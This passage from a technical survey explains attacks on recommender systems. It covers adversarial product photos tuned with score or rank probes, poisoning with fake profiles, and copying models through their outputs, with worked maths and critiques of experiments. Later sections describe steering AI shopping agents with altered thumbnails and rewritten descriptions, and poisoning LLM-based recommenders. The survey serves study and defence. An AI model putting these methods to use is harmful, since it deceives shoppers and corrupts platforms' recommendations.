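Real competitors are unevenly spaced. If probe A passed two extra items and rose 6 places, the solution would be about (1,229, −314), which points 4 degrees away from the true gradient. The example pixel would still come out darker, but only slightly. Sparse competition is worse, because with one item for every 0.05 of score, most likely neither probe would change the product's rank, and the attacker would learn nothing from them.

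### Using fewer probes than features

Each probe requires an upload. Solving for all 2,048 features in each of 20 steps would take 40,960 uploads per product. In their main test, Cohen and colleagues use only 32 probes per step. Infinitely many gradients fit the resulting 32 equations, so the attacker takes the shortest one, known as the *minimum-norm solution*.

In the two-feature example, probe A alone gives a minimum-norm solution of (0.04, 0.08). The second number has the wrong sign, but moving the features in that direction would still raise the score, because 0.6 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.008. Probe B alone gives the exact answer, (0.6, −0.2), because its feature change happens to point along the gradient.

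When the score is linear, the minimum-norm solution is the part of the true gradient that lies in the directions the attacker has probed. If 32 probes pointed in random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space, that part would have about √(32/2,048), or one eighth, of the gradient's length. The estimate would be about 83 degrees away from the true gradient, only slightly better than a random guess. Presumably the attack works because a slight advantage adds up over many pixels and 20 steps.

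An attacker could probably improve on Cohen and colleagues' black-box results against VBPR. They assume only that the score changes smoothly with the photo, so their method estimates the gradient afresh at each step. But VBPR's gradient is the same for every photo, so equations from earlier steps remain valid. An attacker who kept them would have 640 after 20 steps, and by the same rough calculation, the captured share would rise from an eighth to more than half.

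More probes did not always help in their tests. With the full 2,048 per step, the attack on rankings did not raise the hit ratio at all. They attribute this to overfitting, since the exact solution to one random set of equations may not suit another. Rounding may be a more specific cause. VBPR's formula is linear, so 2,048 independent probes with exact scores should recover its gradient almost perfectly, but rank positions are whole numbers. A square system of random equations tends to magnify small rounding errors, while the minimum-norm solution to a smaller system is much less sensitive to them.

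### When the product is off the visible list

Probing only works if the attacker can see where the product ranks. If the list stops at the top 1% and the product ranks 200,000th, every probe shows only that the product isn't listed. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by using helper users, whose histories they choose so that the product appears.

The attacker first creates an account whose only history is the pushed item, and picks another item, j, from its top recommendations. A second account has only j in its history. A third, the helper, has the target user's entire history plus j. Because j resembles the pushed item, adding j raises the pushed item in the helper's list. The rise is usually too small to bring the pushed item to the top, so the attacker runs several steps of the attack on the account that has only j, until the pushed item also reaches the top of the helper's list.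 The attacker then probes with the helper, and switches to the copy of the target's account once the pushed item appears in that copy's list.

The helper's gradient differs a little from the target's because of the extra item. If the target has n items in their history, the correction is

g_target = ((n + 1) · g_helper − g_j) ÷ n,

where g_j is the gradient for the account that has only j.

The formula is exact for the crude recommender that represented Ana by the average of the vectors for the two films she had watched, (0.8, 0.2). Suppose the attacker is promoting film T and adds film S, at (0.3, 0.8), to a copy of her history. The helper's vector becomes (0.633, 0.400), and T's score rises from 0.26 to 0.42. In this recommender, the gradient with respect to a film's vector is the user's vector, so the correction gives (3 × (0.633, 0.400) − (0.3, 0.8)) ÷ 2 = (0.8, 0.2), which is Ana's vector.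 T is still last on the helper's list, so the attacker would also need the preliminary steps.

VBPR learns its user vectors instead of averaging, so the correction is only approximate for it. Ranks add a second error because moving one place can correspond to different changes in score on two users' lists, so g_helper and g_j are in different units and the subtraction mixes them. The error shrinks as the history gets longer, but users in these experiments have only eight or nine items on average.

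### What the experiments found

Cohen and colleagues used data from two parts of Amazon's catalogue. Clothing, Shoes and Jewelry has 127,055 users and 455,412 items, while Electronics has 176,607 users and 224,852 items. Photos are much more useful for recommending clothes than electronics. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a recommender ranks an item the user chose above one the user did not. On Clothing, AUC rose from 0.64 for a version of the model without photos to 0.79 for VBPR, but on Electronics it rose only from 0.83 to 0.85.

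The main test used 100 random user-item pairs, under the assumption that the attacker knew each target user's history and could copy it into a mock account. Each attack had 20 steps of 32 probes, or 640 uploads. The table gives HR@20, the share of pairs in which the item reached the user's top 20.

| Catalogue and model | White-box | Scores | Full ranking | Top 1% of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
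| Clothing, VBPR | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Clothing, DeepStyle | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Electronics, VBPR | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Electronics, DeepStyle | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

With 100 pairs, a hit ratio near one half has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference between 0.58 and 0.53 could easily be chance. With DeepStyle on Clothing, ranks did slightly better than scores. Averaged over the four rows, HR@20 is 0.42 for scores and 0.41 for the full ranking. If the runs are independent, the results are consistent with anything from a 7-point advantage for scores to a 6-point advantage for ranks. Average HR@1, which counts only first place, is 0.29 for both. A shop that hid its scores but left the full ranking visible would have gained little or no protection against this attack.

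White-box access helped much more, averaging 0.75. The black-box attackers were evidently limited by the small number of probes, not by the difference between scores and positions. The white-box results also show that a photo can strongly influence recommendations even where it hardly improves them. On Electronics, photos raised AUC by only 2%, yet a white-box attacker could get about six in ten randomly chosen products into the target's top 20.

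Truncating the ranking made the attack much less effective on Clothing, where HR@20 fell from 0.53 to 0.23 with VBPR and from 0.54 to 0.10 with DeepStyle. In three of the four rows, HR@1, HR@10 and HR@20 are identical for the truncated list, so every product that reached the top 20 also reached first place. This may be because the hard part is getting the product into the visible list, after which the attacker can steer it as usual.

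The exception is Electronics with VBPR, where the attacker who saw only the top 1% reached 0.50, against 0.27 for the one who saw the full ranking. The difference is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The extra information itself can't have hurt the attack, because an attacker with the full ranking could ignore everything below the top 1% and use helper users too. Either helper users are a better strategy in this one case, or something went wrong in the experiment.

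Cohen and colleagues do not explain the 0.50 result. The preliminary steps might help, since they push the product towards a user who already likes similar things, and the attack generally works faster on products that suit the user. But the same steps were available on Clothing, where the truncated list did much worse, and on Electronics with DeepStyle, where it reached only 0.20. Without a good explanation, it would be unwise to conclude from the 0.50 that a short list is safe or unsafe.

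### Uploads, steps and larger audiences

An attacker can use fewer uploads by accepting more visible damage to the photo. On Clothing with VBPR and full rankings, 64 probes per step reached a hit ratio of about 0.5 in 8 steps, or 512 uploads. With 16 probes per step, the attack took 15 steps but only 240 uploads, and it left more noise in the image. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main test, in which 640 uploads reached only 0.53, though sampling error may explain part of the mismatch.

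With 64 probes per step, attacks using scores and attacks using full rankings also had very similar hit ratios throughout the 20 steps. Products that already suited the targeted user rose faster. But Cohen and colleagues report that even among products that started below place 100,000, the attack using rankings moved most to the top of the user's list within 20 steps.

Copying one person's history promotes an item only narrowly, so they also tested wider audiences. The *segment* attack targets everyone who has bought a certain item, such as a particular Adidas shoe. The attacker creates one mock user whose history contains only that item and optimises the promoted item's photo for that user, without knowing who the real buyers are.

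To promote the product to the general population, the attacker creates 200 mock users, each with one random item. Optimising for each mock user in turn failed because a change that raised the product's score for one user lowered it for many others. Concentrating on receptive users worked better. Before each step, the attacker sorts the mock users from most to least receptive to the product and optimises for the one a quarter of the way down the list.

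The attacks worked best on a known individual, less well on a segment of users, and least well on the general population. Even with white-box access, the hit ratio stayed below 0.3. With only the top 1% visible, the general attack put the product in the top 20 of about 1.6% of users. In the Clothing data, that would be about 2,000 people reached with a single altered photo.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

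The attacker can use the chain rule only if they can calculate ∂f/∂p, which requires having the same image network as the shop and preparing images in the same way. This is plausible if the shop uses a public network, but some recommenders train their own. Liu and Larson attack one of these, DVBPR, which learns to extract features and to recommend at the same time. An attacker facing such a system would have to guess the network or fall back on probing pixels. If the shop compresses uploads, the attacker also has to reproduce the compression to get the features right.

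The attack requires the shop to recalculate the photo's features and the product's score immediately after each upload, using a model that has not changed since the last probe. If the shop refreshed its scores once a day, 640 uploads would take 21 months. The seller could list 32 copies of the product and test a whole step at once, but each copy would be a new item with its own learned vector, so differences in score would not come from the photos alone. The mock user also adds a delay, because VBPR has to learn a vector for a new account before it can rank anything.

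A product whose picture changes 640 times is easy to spot in a log. Liu and Larson suggest that platforms stop sellers from changing an image once customers start interacting with the item. This would protect established products, but a new listing with no clicks would remain open to probing, because the attacker's mock users only need to look at the recommendations. A simple cap on the number of changes would be safer.

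The assumption that the attacker can see the full ranking matters most for the comparison between scores and ranks. Both attackers can follow the pushed item anywhere in the catalogue, one by its score and the other by its position, whereas real services mostly return only the top of the list. Cohen and colleagues did not compare top-k scores with top-k ranks.

Exact scores could be much more useful to an attacker than a short ranked list, because items near the top are far apart in score. A helper user might bring the product into the top 20, but most probes would then leave its rank unchanged, while an exact score would show the effect of each one. Scores and full rankings are almost equally useful, but that may not hold for short lists.

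### Later attacks that need no feedback

Most later image attacks on recommenders avoid the problem by not using the target's output. Liu and Larson published theirs a month after Cohen and colleagues. In their *expert attack*, the seller picks a popular product as a *hook* and adds noise to the pushed item's photo until its features resemble the hook's. On Amazon's men's clothing, the hook was a pair of Levi's 501 jeans. The seller needs the image network and a rough idea of what sells, but no scores, ranks or mock users. In a simpler version that doesn't need the network, the seller pastes a picture of the jeans into the product photo, with a caption suggesting that the two go together.

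The test used 1,000 new products and 34,244 users. A first recommender picked 1,000 candidates for each user, and a second, visual one ranked the new product among them. With VBPR as the visual recommender, a product with an untouched photo reached the top five for 0.17% of users, compared with 0.27% for the pasted jeans, 1.5% for the expert attack and 26.8% for an insider who could read the users' vectors. The gap between the expert and the insider suggests how much information about users helps an attacker, and an outsider can get some of that information from feedback. These figures can't be compared directly with Cohen and colleagues' hit ratios, because a product in this test competes with about 1,000 items, not hundreds of thousands.

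Without feedback, the seller also cannot tell when a hook is a bad choice. On Tradesy, a second-hand clothing site, the expert attack used a grey coat as the hook. Against a recommender that simply matched customers with similar-looking items, the attack lowered the hit rate from 0.03% to 0.02%. A seller who could see even the product's rank might have noticed the drop and tried another hook.

More recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to make the altered photos look more natural. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) introduced one such method and criticised earlier attacks for visible distortion and uneven results. In *SC-DAG*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2025) change only meaningful parts of the picture and guide the changes with a reference photo chosen for its popularity and its similarity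 to the product. As with Liu and Larson's hook, the attacker has to know what is popular.

*AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the image network. The attacker sees no scores or ranks, but has the purchase histories of 10% of users and the photos of the products they bought. A model learns those users' tastes, and a small network converts them into changes that a diffusion model works into the promoted item's photo. On men's clothing with VBPR, HR@20 was 4.5%, compared with 1.2% for the best competing method, which copies the visual style of popular products. On Tradesy the two methods tied at 1.4%.

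The histories may contribute less than this design suggests. When Ling and colleagues trained the attack on Tradesy and used it on Amazon without any Amazon histories, HR@20 was still 4.3%. When they turned off the taste-based changes and only passed the photo through the diffusion process, HR@20 was 2.3%, about half the full effect. Some of the gain seems to come from how the diffusion model redraws a photo, regardless of who the customers are.

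Their results also suggest how much an attacker gains from knowing the image network. When they ran Liu and Larson's expert attack in a black-box test on men's clothing with VBPR, it moved promoted items into the top five for only 0.02% of users, compared with 1.5% in the original experiment. Other differences between the experiments, including the choice of products, may explain part of the drop.

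### Images and text aimed at AI shoppers

Some work from 2025 and 2026 targets AI agents that look at a shop's pages and choose a product for the user. These agents don't have to score each item separately, but a seller can still tune a listing to them. The methods for doing this use quite different feedback.

*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests a method that needs no feedback. The researchers added false promotional cues to the picture of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi and left the page's text alone. The agent then chose that pack 76.67% of the time, up from 10%. When the page also showed a low customer rating for the pack, the agent chose it 23.33% of the time. The experiment compared only three packs of one drink, so the percentages are weak evidence about shops in general. The method is also cruder than hidden noise because a person looking at the picture could read the claims.

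*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) describes an attack that gets score feedback from a stand-in for the target model. The attacker adds noise to a product's thumbnail so that an image-reading model associates it with a chosen phrase. To find a good phrase, the researchers used an open model, Qwen-2.5VL-32B, as the stand-in and read its internal scores and its probability of choosing the product. General phrases such as "Best" followed by the product category worked best. The attack doesn't need scores from the target, as long as the stand-in has similar preferences.

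*GEO-Bench* (2026) is a recent example of pure rank feedback, although with text instead of pictures. One of its attackers is a language model that writes up to 60 words to add to a product description, sees the product's rank among its competitors, and then writes another version. The list is short and complete, so the attacker always gets a rank. But ten products allow only ten ranks, and a better description may not change the product's position. Cohen and colleagues' numerical method would work poorly with such coarse feedback, whereas a language model can also use its general knowledge of advertising.

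*Visual Persuasion* (2026) uses the richest feedback of all. An AI image editor revises a product photo in rounds while keeping the product unchanged. Between rounds, it receives a written account of the photo's strengths and weaknesses and of what could have led the AI shoppers to choose differently. Such an explanation can be more useful than an exact score. With only a score, the attacker has to test many variants to find out what to change, whereas a comment such as "the background is too plain" can identify the problem directly. An AI shopping service that explains its choices could therefore help a seller more than one that displays numbers.

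*VENOMREC* (2026) promotes products in recommenders built on language models that read both text and images, but it poisons data instead of probing.

### Making the recommender less sensitive

Hiding scores and ranks cannot stop an attack that needs neither. The alternative is to make the recommender less sensitive to small changes in a photo. *Adversarial training* is meant to do this by including deliberately altered examples in the training data. Liu and Larson tested AMR, an existing recommender trained this way, and found it no safer on men's clothing. Their expert attack put the promoted item in the top five for 1.85% of users, compared with 1.5% for ordinary VBPR. JPEG compression and reduced colour depth did not reliably undo the alterations either, except at settings strong enough to risk destroying the useful content of every picture.

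*Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) reports much better protection. Its training method treats every product as a possible target and alters image and text features together, in coordinated directions. The researchers tested it against a white-box attacker who could change both sets of features by up to 10% of their length. On Amazon's sports products with VBPR, the attack raised the average share of users who saw an unpopular product in their top 50 from 0.025% to 7.25%. After the new training, the share under attack was 0.026%. The protection was weaker on baby products, where the attack still raised the share from 0.62% to 1.54%.

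The defence makes recommendations worse for everyone. It lowered Recall@10, the share of held-out purchases that appear in the top ten, by 5% to 18%, depending on the dataset and model. Xian and colleagues let the attacker alter the features directly, without producing a photo. This gives the attacker more freedom than a real seller has within the same 10% limit, but a seller who redesigns the whole picture, or pastes in a pair of jeans, may change the features by much more than 10%.

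## Tuning fake user profiles from recommendation lists

Data poisoning changes the recommender model itself, whereas an altered photo changes only one product's score. The attacker creates fake accounts, and the recommender gives them the same weight as real accounts the next time it trains.

An attacker who wants to push film T might create accounts that watch T together with P and Q. To fit these accounts, matrix factorisation moves T's vector closer to those of P and Q. Suppose the first batch moves T from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.7) and nothing else changes. Ana's score for T rises from 0.26 to 0.46, which lifts T past S, but her top three are still P, Q and R. A second batch moves T to (0.5, 0.6) and raises its score to 0.52, just enough to replace R in third place. An attacker who could read Ana's scores would see that the first batch raised T's score by 0.20 and the second by only 0.06,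 but one who could see only her top three would think the first batch had failed.

### Observer accounts

In practice the attacker can't see Ana's list at all, because sites show personal recommendations only to the person they are for. The usual solution is to run a second set of accounts just for reading lists, much like the mock users in the photo attacks. Some papers call them pretend users and others spy users, but "observer accounts" describes them better. After adding some fake profiles, the attacker works out

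r = (number of observers whose top k includes the pushed item) ÷ (number of observers).

This is HR@k measured on the attacker's own accounts, and it requires no scores. It is coarse, because with 50 observers r can take only 51 values. If the pushed item reaches the lists of 1% of real users and the observers are typical of them, there is about a 60% chance that no observer sees it.

### KGAttack step by step

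*Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (2022) introduces KGAttack, which uses this count to learn what makes a good fake profile. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually chooses those that lead to high rewards more often. "KG" stands for knowledge graph, a database of facts about the items, such as which films share a director.

The *state* is the set of items already in the fake profile, and the *action* is to add another item. A catalogue offers thousands of choices at every step, so the program uses the knowledge graph to narrow them down to items related to ones it is already considering. After completing three profiles, it injects them and reads the recommendation lists of 50 observers. The *reward* is r, the share of those lists that include the pushed item.

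The *update* uses a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The program keeps a running estimate of the reward it expects. Let A be the actual reward minus the expected one, and let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO adjusts the program to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip keeps ρ within the stated limits. Suppose the program expected two observers in 50 to see the pushed item and three did. A is then 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, so the actions behind that result become more likely. If one of them had a probability of 0.10 and ε is 0.2, a common choice, the formula gives no further benefit for raising it above 0.12. This cap stops one lucky reading from changing the program too much.

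The budget is 75 fake profiles, so a full run gives the attacker 25 readings, or 1,250 lists.

### CopyAttack and PoisonRec

KGAttack's reward follows that of *CopyAttack*, which Fan, Ma and colleagues (2020) present in *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles*. In CopyAttack, the attacker copies real people's histories from another site instead of inventing them. The program chooses which history to copy and how much of it to keep around the pushed film. The reward is also the hit ratio over 50 observers, read after every three injections, but the limit is 30 profiles, which allows ten readings.

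PoisonRec, by Song, Li and colleagues (2020), builds fake behaviour one item at a time, as KGAttack does. It arranges the items in a binary tree, so it makes a series of two-way choices instead of one choice among thousands. Song and colleagues tested it on eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets, using only reward signals that a strict black-box attacker can get. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023), by Zeng, Li and colleagues, compares the information that various attacks need. For both PoisonRec and CopyAttack, the amount needed grows with the length of the recommendation list and the number of training rounds, so both learn from lists, not scores.

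The attacker might not need observers to get such a signal. A marketplace that tells sellers how often it displayed their products gives them a hit count over all its real customers.

Fan and colleagues' results show how much this feedback helps an attacker. They attacked recommenders built from two MovieLens datasets to promote 50 films with fewer than ten interactions each. The table gives HR@20.

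| Attack | MovieLens 10M | MovieLens 20M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.038 | 0.046 |
| Random profiles | 0.039 | 0.047 |
| Random profiles that include the pushed film (best version) | 0.177 | 0.102 |
| CopyAttack | 0.260 | 0.270 |

The method in the third row needs no feedback from the target. On the first dataset, copying people who liked the film produced much of the final hit ratio, and adding feedback raised the ratio by about half. On the second dataset, feedback more than doubled it.

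The absolute numbers make the attack look more effective than it was. Like Yue and colleagues, Fan and colleagues ranked each film against only 100 random others, so chance alone would put a film in the top 20 about 19.8% of the time. CopyAttack therefore raised very obscure films to slightly better than average, which is far short of showing them to a quarter of users. KGAttack's tests also count hits among 100 sampled items.

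The attacker in these experiments also gets feedback unusually fast. Fan and colleagues attacked PinSage, a neural network that computes a user's or item's vector from its neighbours in the data. They froze its parameters after training, so new profiles affected the output without retraining. On a site that retrained once a day, ten readings would take ten days. Ten readings are very few for training several neural networks, so the attacker presumably has to repeat the whole run many times. Researchers can reset a simulated site between runs, but an attacker can't easily undo the effects of earlier fake accounts on a real one. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field, lists inefficient use of data and unstable learning as weaknesses of reinforcement-learning attacks in general.

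### When the count stays at zero

An attacker learns nothing from a hit count until the item enters somebody's top k. In a catalogue of 10,000 items, for example, the pushed item might rank 5,000th for every observer, then rise to 500th after the attacker adds some well-chosen fake profiles. On a site that shows 20 items, the hit count is zero both before and after. Yet if the scores follow a normal distribution, the item's score has moved 57% of the way to the top 20.

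Zero rewards also stop the learning. If every reading so far has been zero, the program predicts zero, A is zero, and PPO does not favor any action over another. Profiles that pushed the item down to 8,000th place would get the same reward as those that lifted it to 500th.

Suppose each batch of three good profiles raises the item's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The attacker would see the first hit after 29 batches, or 87 profiles, which is more than KGAttack's budget. An attacker with exact scores would see the gain after the first batch. If the attacker could scroll through a longer list of 500 items, the first hit would come after 17 batches, or 51 profiles.

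The sampled tests hide much of this difficulty. An item in 500th place out of 10,000 ranks below only about five of 100 random items, so it would count as a hit at k = 20. In effect, the test checks whether an item is in the top fifth of the catalogue. If the researchers calculate the reward the same way, their program is rewarded across about 2,000 places where a real attacker would see nothing.

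A real attacker can reduce the problem by choosing observers who already like similar items, since the pushed item will reach their lists first. This gives earlier feedback, but it favors profiles that work on an easy audience and may not work on other users.

### Does richer feedback help?

No published experiment seems to compare a hit count with exact scores as the reward for such an attack, or to vary the length of the list the attacker reads. Fan and colleagues report hit ratios for lists of 5, 10 and 20 items, but these measure the attack's success, not the feedback the attacker used.

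*DRLAttack* (2025) tests two reward signals with the same type of neural network. The first counts how many of 30 observers have the target item in their recommendation lists. The second also rewards the item's position, so that in a list of ten, a hit in last place earns 2 points and a hit in first place earns 11. Across all the reported settings, HR@10 averaged 0.093 with the plain count and 0.094 with position added. The small difference isn't very surprising, because position gives no information while the item is off the list, which is when the attacker needs it most. Replacing the network with one designed for sequences raised the average to 0.20.

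More observers seemed to help. On MovieLens-100K, the full method's hit ratio rose from 0.09 with 20 observers to 0.34 with 70. On MovieLens-1M, it rose from 0.08 to 0.20, 0.24 and then 0.27, but *DRLAttack* reports the same four numbers in the same order for increasing the share of fake accounts from 1% to 10%. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

The black-box test also measured success on 100 made-up observer accounts instead of real users. On MovieLens-100K, with fake accounts equal to 1% of users, a random attack that used no feedback scored 0.02 on the observer accounts, compared with 0.002 on real users in the white-box test. Observer accounts may be easier to influence than real users, in which case an attacker who relied on them would overestimate the attack's success.

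### Attacks that never look at the output

The oldest poisoning attacks use no feedback. In a *bandwagon attack*, for example, the attacker makes each fake user like the pushed item and several popular ones, hoping that the recommender will associate these items.

An attacker who knows the algorithm can do better. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, target a recommender that treats users and items as points in a network, with a link for each rating. To recommend items to user u, it simulates a random walk that starts at u, follows links at random, favours high ratings, and jumps back to u with probability α at each step. The score of an item is the share of time the walk spends there, which comes from solving

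p_u = (1 − α) · Q · p_u + α · e_u,

where p_u lists the shares, Q contains the probabilities of following each link, and e_u marks the starting point.

Fang and colleagues' attacker wants to maximise the hit ratio, but it depends on the fake ratings in a very complicated way, which is a version of the problem above. The attacker therefore optimises an approximation based on the walk's scores. They let the fake ratings take fractional values, improve them by gradient descent, and convert them to whole stars at the end. Because the attacker runs the algorithm on their own computer, they get the fine-grained signal that the site withholds.

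With fake users equal to 1% of normal users, the attack put one unpopular item in the top-ten lists of about 580 times as many people, though the initial number was tiny. In one comparison on an unpopular item, the attack had a hit ratio of 0.4%, while an attack designed for another kind of recommender had 0.0%. The fake profiles also worked to some extent against a matrix factorisation model, which they were not designed for.

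Later attacks need less knowledge of the target. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) reports success without knowing the target's architecture and with only part of its interaction data. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) trains its attacker on a local simulator and uses the simulator's predicted scores as the reward, much as Yue and colleagues use a copied model to plan their attacks.

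Zeng and colleagues' own method, PC-Attack, never queries the target. The attacker first uses public datasets from other sites to learn how networks of users and items are usually structured. The attacker then collects a small part of the target's data, starting from a bestseller and following links to its buyers and the other items they bought. The method uses this sample to estimate which items would make the pushed item resemble as many others as possible if they appeared alongside it, and adds those items to the fake profiles.

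Hiding scores or ranks doesn't help against this attack, just as it doesn't help against the photo attacks that use no feedback, because the attacker's information comes from the data that goes into the recommender. A site would have to make that data harder to collect, for instance by hiding customers' purchase histories, or get better at catching fake accounts. Fang and colleagues tested a detector trained on examples of their own fake users, and it still missed 20% to 50% of them.

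### Language models as attackers and targets

Some recent work uses generative models to make fake users more convincing. In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025), language-model agents write reviews as well as ratings. The method is meant for attackers who know little about the target, and the paper criticises earlier attacks for needing real users' data from inside the system. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate varied fake users, because groups of similar accounts are easier to detect. Both papers mainly improve how fake profiles are generated, rather than how attackers use feedback.

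Other attacks target recommenders that are language models. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a model that reads a customer's history as text and writes the title of the next item. The nearest thing to a score in such a system is the probability of each token in the title. The attacker can't see these probabilities, the model's parameters or the instructions in its prompt, but can send a limited number of histories and read the recommendations. The attacker also has 20% of the real interaction data. With the recommendations and this data, the attacker builds an imitation of the target, rewrites the pushed item's title to resemble titles that the imitation often recommends, and adds fake users numbering 2% of the real ones.

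On Amazon beauty products, the attack raised HR@10 for very unpopular items from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. If HR@10 is read as a share of the 40,226 users, the attack raised the number of people reached from about 4 to about 16, using about 800 fake accounts. On a dataset of books, HR@10 stayed at zero.

A hit count would be useless here at these rates. An attacker would need about 9,500 observers to expect a single hit before the attack, and even afterward there would be only a 2% chance that any of 50 observers would see one. Zhao and colleagues can measure such small changes because they have access to the whole simulated site, but a real attacker would have little idea whether the attack had worked.

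*The Like Trap* (2026) describes an attack on AI agents that use a recommender. The attacker must know that the recommender matches users by what they have liked, a type of algorithm that companies such as Pinterest and Twitter have described publicly. This knowledge can replace some of the feedback, as it did for Fang and colleagues.

*AlignPoison* (2026) plants a promotion that depends on the customer's history. It targets a *generative recommender*, which writes out a short code for the next item piece by piece. In one example, a digital caliper in the customer's history triggers the promotion of a metal hose clamp. The researchers compare the clamp's position for the same customer using saved copies of the models from before and after the poisoning, which an outside attacker would not have. To check the result through observer accounts, an attacker would have to put the caliper in their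 histories. An operator using ordinary test accounts could easily miss the attack.

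## Copying a recommender through its outputs

An attacker who copies a recommender can query the copy in private as often as they like and see all of its scores. Some attackers only want the recommender itself. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) describes copying through public interfaces as a growing form of intellectual property theft.

The training method is *knowledge distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Companies use it to make large models cheaper to run. A company compressing its own recommender has the original data and the teacher's score for any item, but an attacker has only what the interface returns.

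### Matching numbers and matching order

With score feedback, the attacker can train the copy to match the target's scores. Suppose the target gives Ana's top three films 0.76, 0.74 and 0.50, and the half-trained copy gives them 0.70, 0.80 and 0.50. The squared errors sum to 0.0036 + 0.0036 + 0 = 0.0072, and training adjusts the copy to reduce that total. A common alternative is to convert both sets of scores into shares with softmax and train the copy to match the target's shares.

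With rank feedback, the attacker has no numbers to match and can only check whether the copy puts the films in the right order. Yue and colleagues use this loss:

L = 1/(k − 1) · Σ max(0, s_{i+1} − s_i + λ₁) + 1/k · Σ max(0, n_i − s_i + λ₂).

Here s_i is the copy's score for the item the target ranked i-th, and n_i is its score for a randomly drawn item not on the list. The first sum runs over the k − 1 pairs of adjacent items on the list and penalises the copy for putting them in the wrong order. The second runs over all k listed items and penalises the copy for scoring unlisted items above listed ones. The margins λ₁ and λ₂ set how far the correct item's score must exceed the other item's score.

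Suppose the list is P, Q, R, the unlisted films are S, T and U, and both margins are 0.5. The copy currently scores P at 2.0, Q at 2.3, R at 1.0, S at 0.8, T at 0.2 and U at 1.2.

| Comparison | Penalty |
|---|---|
| P should beat Q | max(0, 2.3 − 2.0 + 0.5) = 0.8 |
| Q should beat R | max(0, 1.0 − 2.3 + 0.5) = 0 |
| P should beat S | max(0, 0.8 − 2.0 + 0.5) = 0 |
| Q should beat T | max(0, 0.2 − 2.3 + 0.5) = 0 |
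| R should beat U | max(0, 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.5) = 0.7 |

The neighbour penalties average 0.40 and the others average 0.23, so the loss is 0.63. Training will raise P and R and lower Q and U. Once P reaches 2.4, Q 1.8, R 1.2 and U 0.6, all five penalties are zero. A new random draw could still pair R with S and give a penalty of 0.1, but the order of P, Q and R provides no further training signal.

The copy now has gaps of 0.6 between P and Q and between Q and R, while the target's gaps are 0.02 and 0.24. The loss doesn't penalize any gap of at least 0.5 in the right order, so the copy reproduces the target's order but not its spacing. With the margin of 0.75 that Yue and colleagues chose for MovieLens, a copy with zero loss on a list of 100 films would have to score the first film at least 74 points above the hundredth, however close together the target's scores were.

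Engineers who compress recommenders often use a different list loss, called RRD. *Dual Correction Strategy for Ranking Distillation in Top-N Recommender System* (2021) gives its formula, which treats the copy's scores as odds in a series of draws:

p = Π exp(s_i) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all items not yet drawn).

The half-trained copy would draw P first with a probability of 28%, then Q with 51%, then R with 29%, so the probability p of drawing the whole list is 4.0%. The corrected scores raise p to 6.9%. Training maximises p, which compares each listed film with every unlisted one instead of with a single random film. Because p never quite reaches 1, training keeps pushing the scores apart.

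### Growing the queries

The attacker also needs viewing or shopping histories to submit to the recommender. Yue and colleagues' attacker has no real ones and has to invent them. The simplest way is to string random items together. Their better method starts with one random item, submits it, adds an item from the returned top-100 list to the history, and submits the longer history. Repeating this up to the maximum length produces a sequence in which every item after the first was recommended.

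This works because sequential recommenders learn to predict a person's next action from earlier ones, so their suggestions are plausible next actions. The grown sequences matched the item distribution of the real training data much more closely than random sequences did, and they should also be harder for the site to spot.

Yue and colleagues allowed the attacker 5,000 sequences and tested NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M film ratings, Steam video games and Amazon beauty products. On MovieLens-1M, 5,000 sequences contain about as many clicks as the whole dataset, which is a lot for an attack that is supposed to be limited. On Steam, they contain only about 6% as many clicks as the dataset.

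The table gives Agr@10, averaged over the three architectures.

| Dataset | Random sequences | Grown sequences |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Steam | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.452 | 0.574 |

Two random top-ten lists from the MovieLens catalogue would agree at a rate of about 0.003, so all of these copies learned a great deal. Grown sequences produced closer copies than random ones in eight of the nine cases. The exception was NARM on beauty products, where agreement was 0.51 with random sequences and 0.43 with grown ones.

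The copies also kept about 94.5% of the original's Recall@10, the hit rate against 100 random items described earlier. Recall is a poor measure of how faithful the copies are, because two recommenders can be equally good at guessing what people want and still recommend different things. In separate totals, the copies trained on random sequences kept 94.8% of the original's recall and those trained on grown sequences kept 94.4%, although the latter agreed with the original far more often.

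Recommenders for beauty products were the hardest to copy, probably because the data are so sparse, with 54,542 products and about nine interactions per user. To test this, Yue and colleagues removed rare products and inactive users until every remaining user and product had at least five, six, seven or eight interactions. As the minimum rose from five to eight, agreement between the SASRec model and its copy rose from 0.65 to 0.79. But the filter also shrinks the catalogue, which makes copying easier on its own, so the test doesn't show how much of the rise came from denser data.

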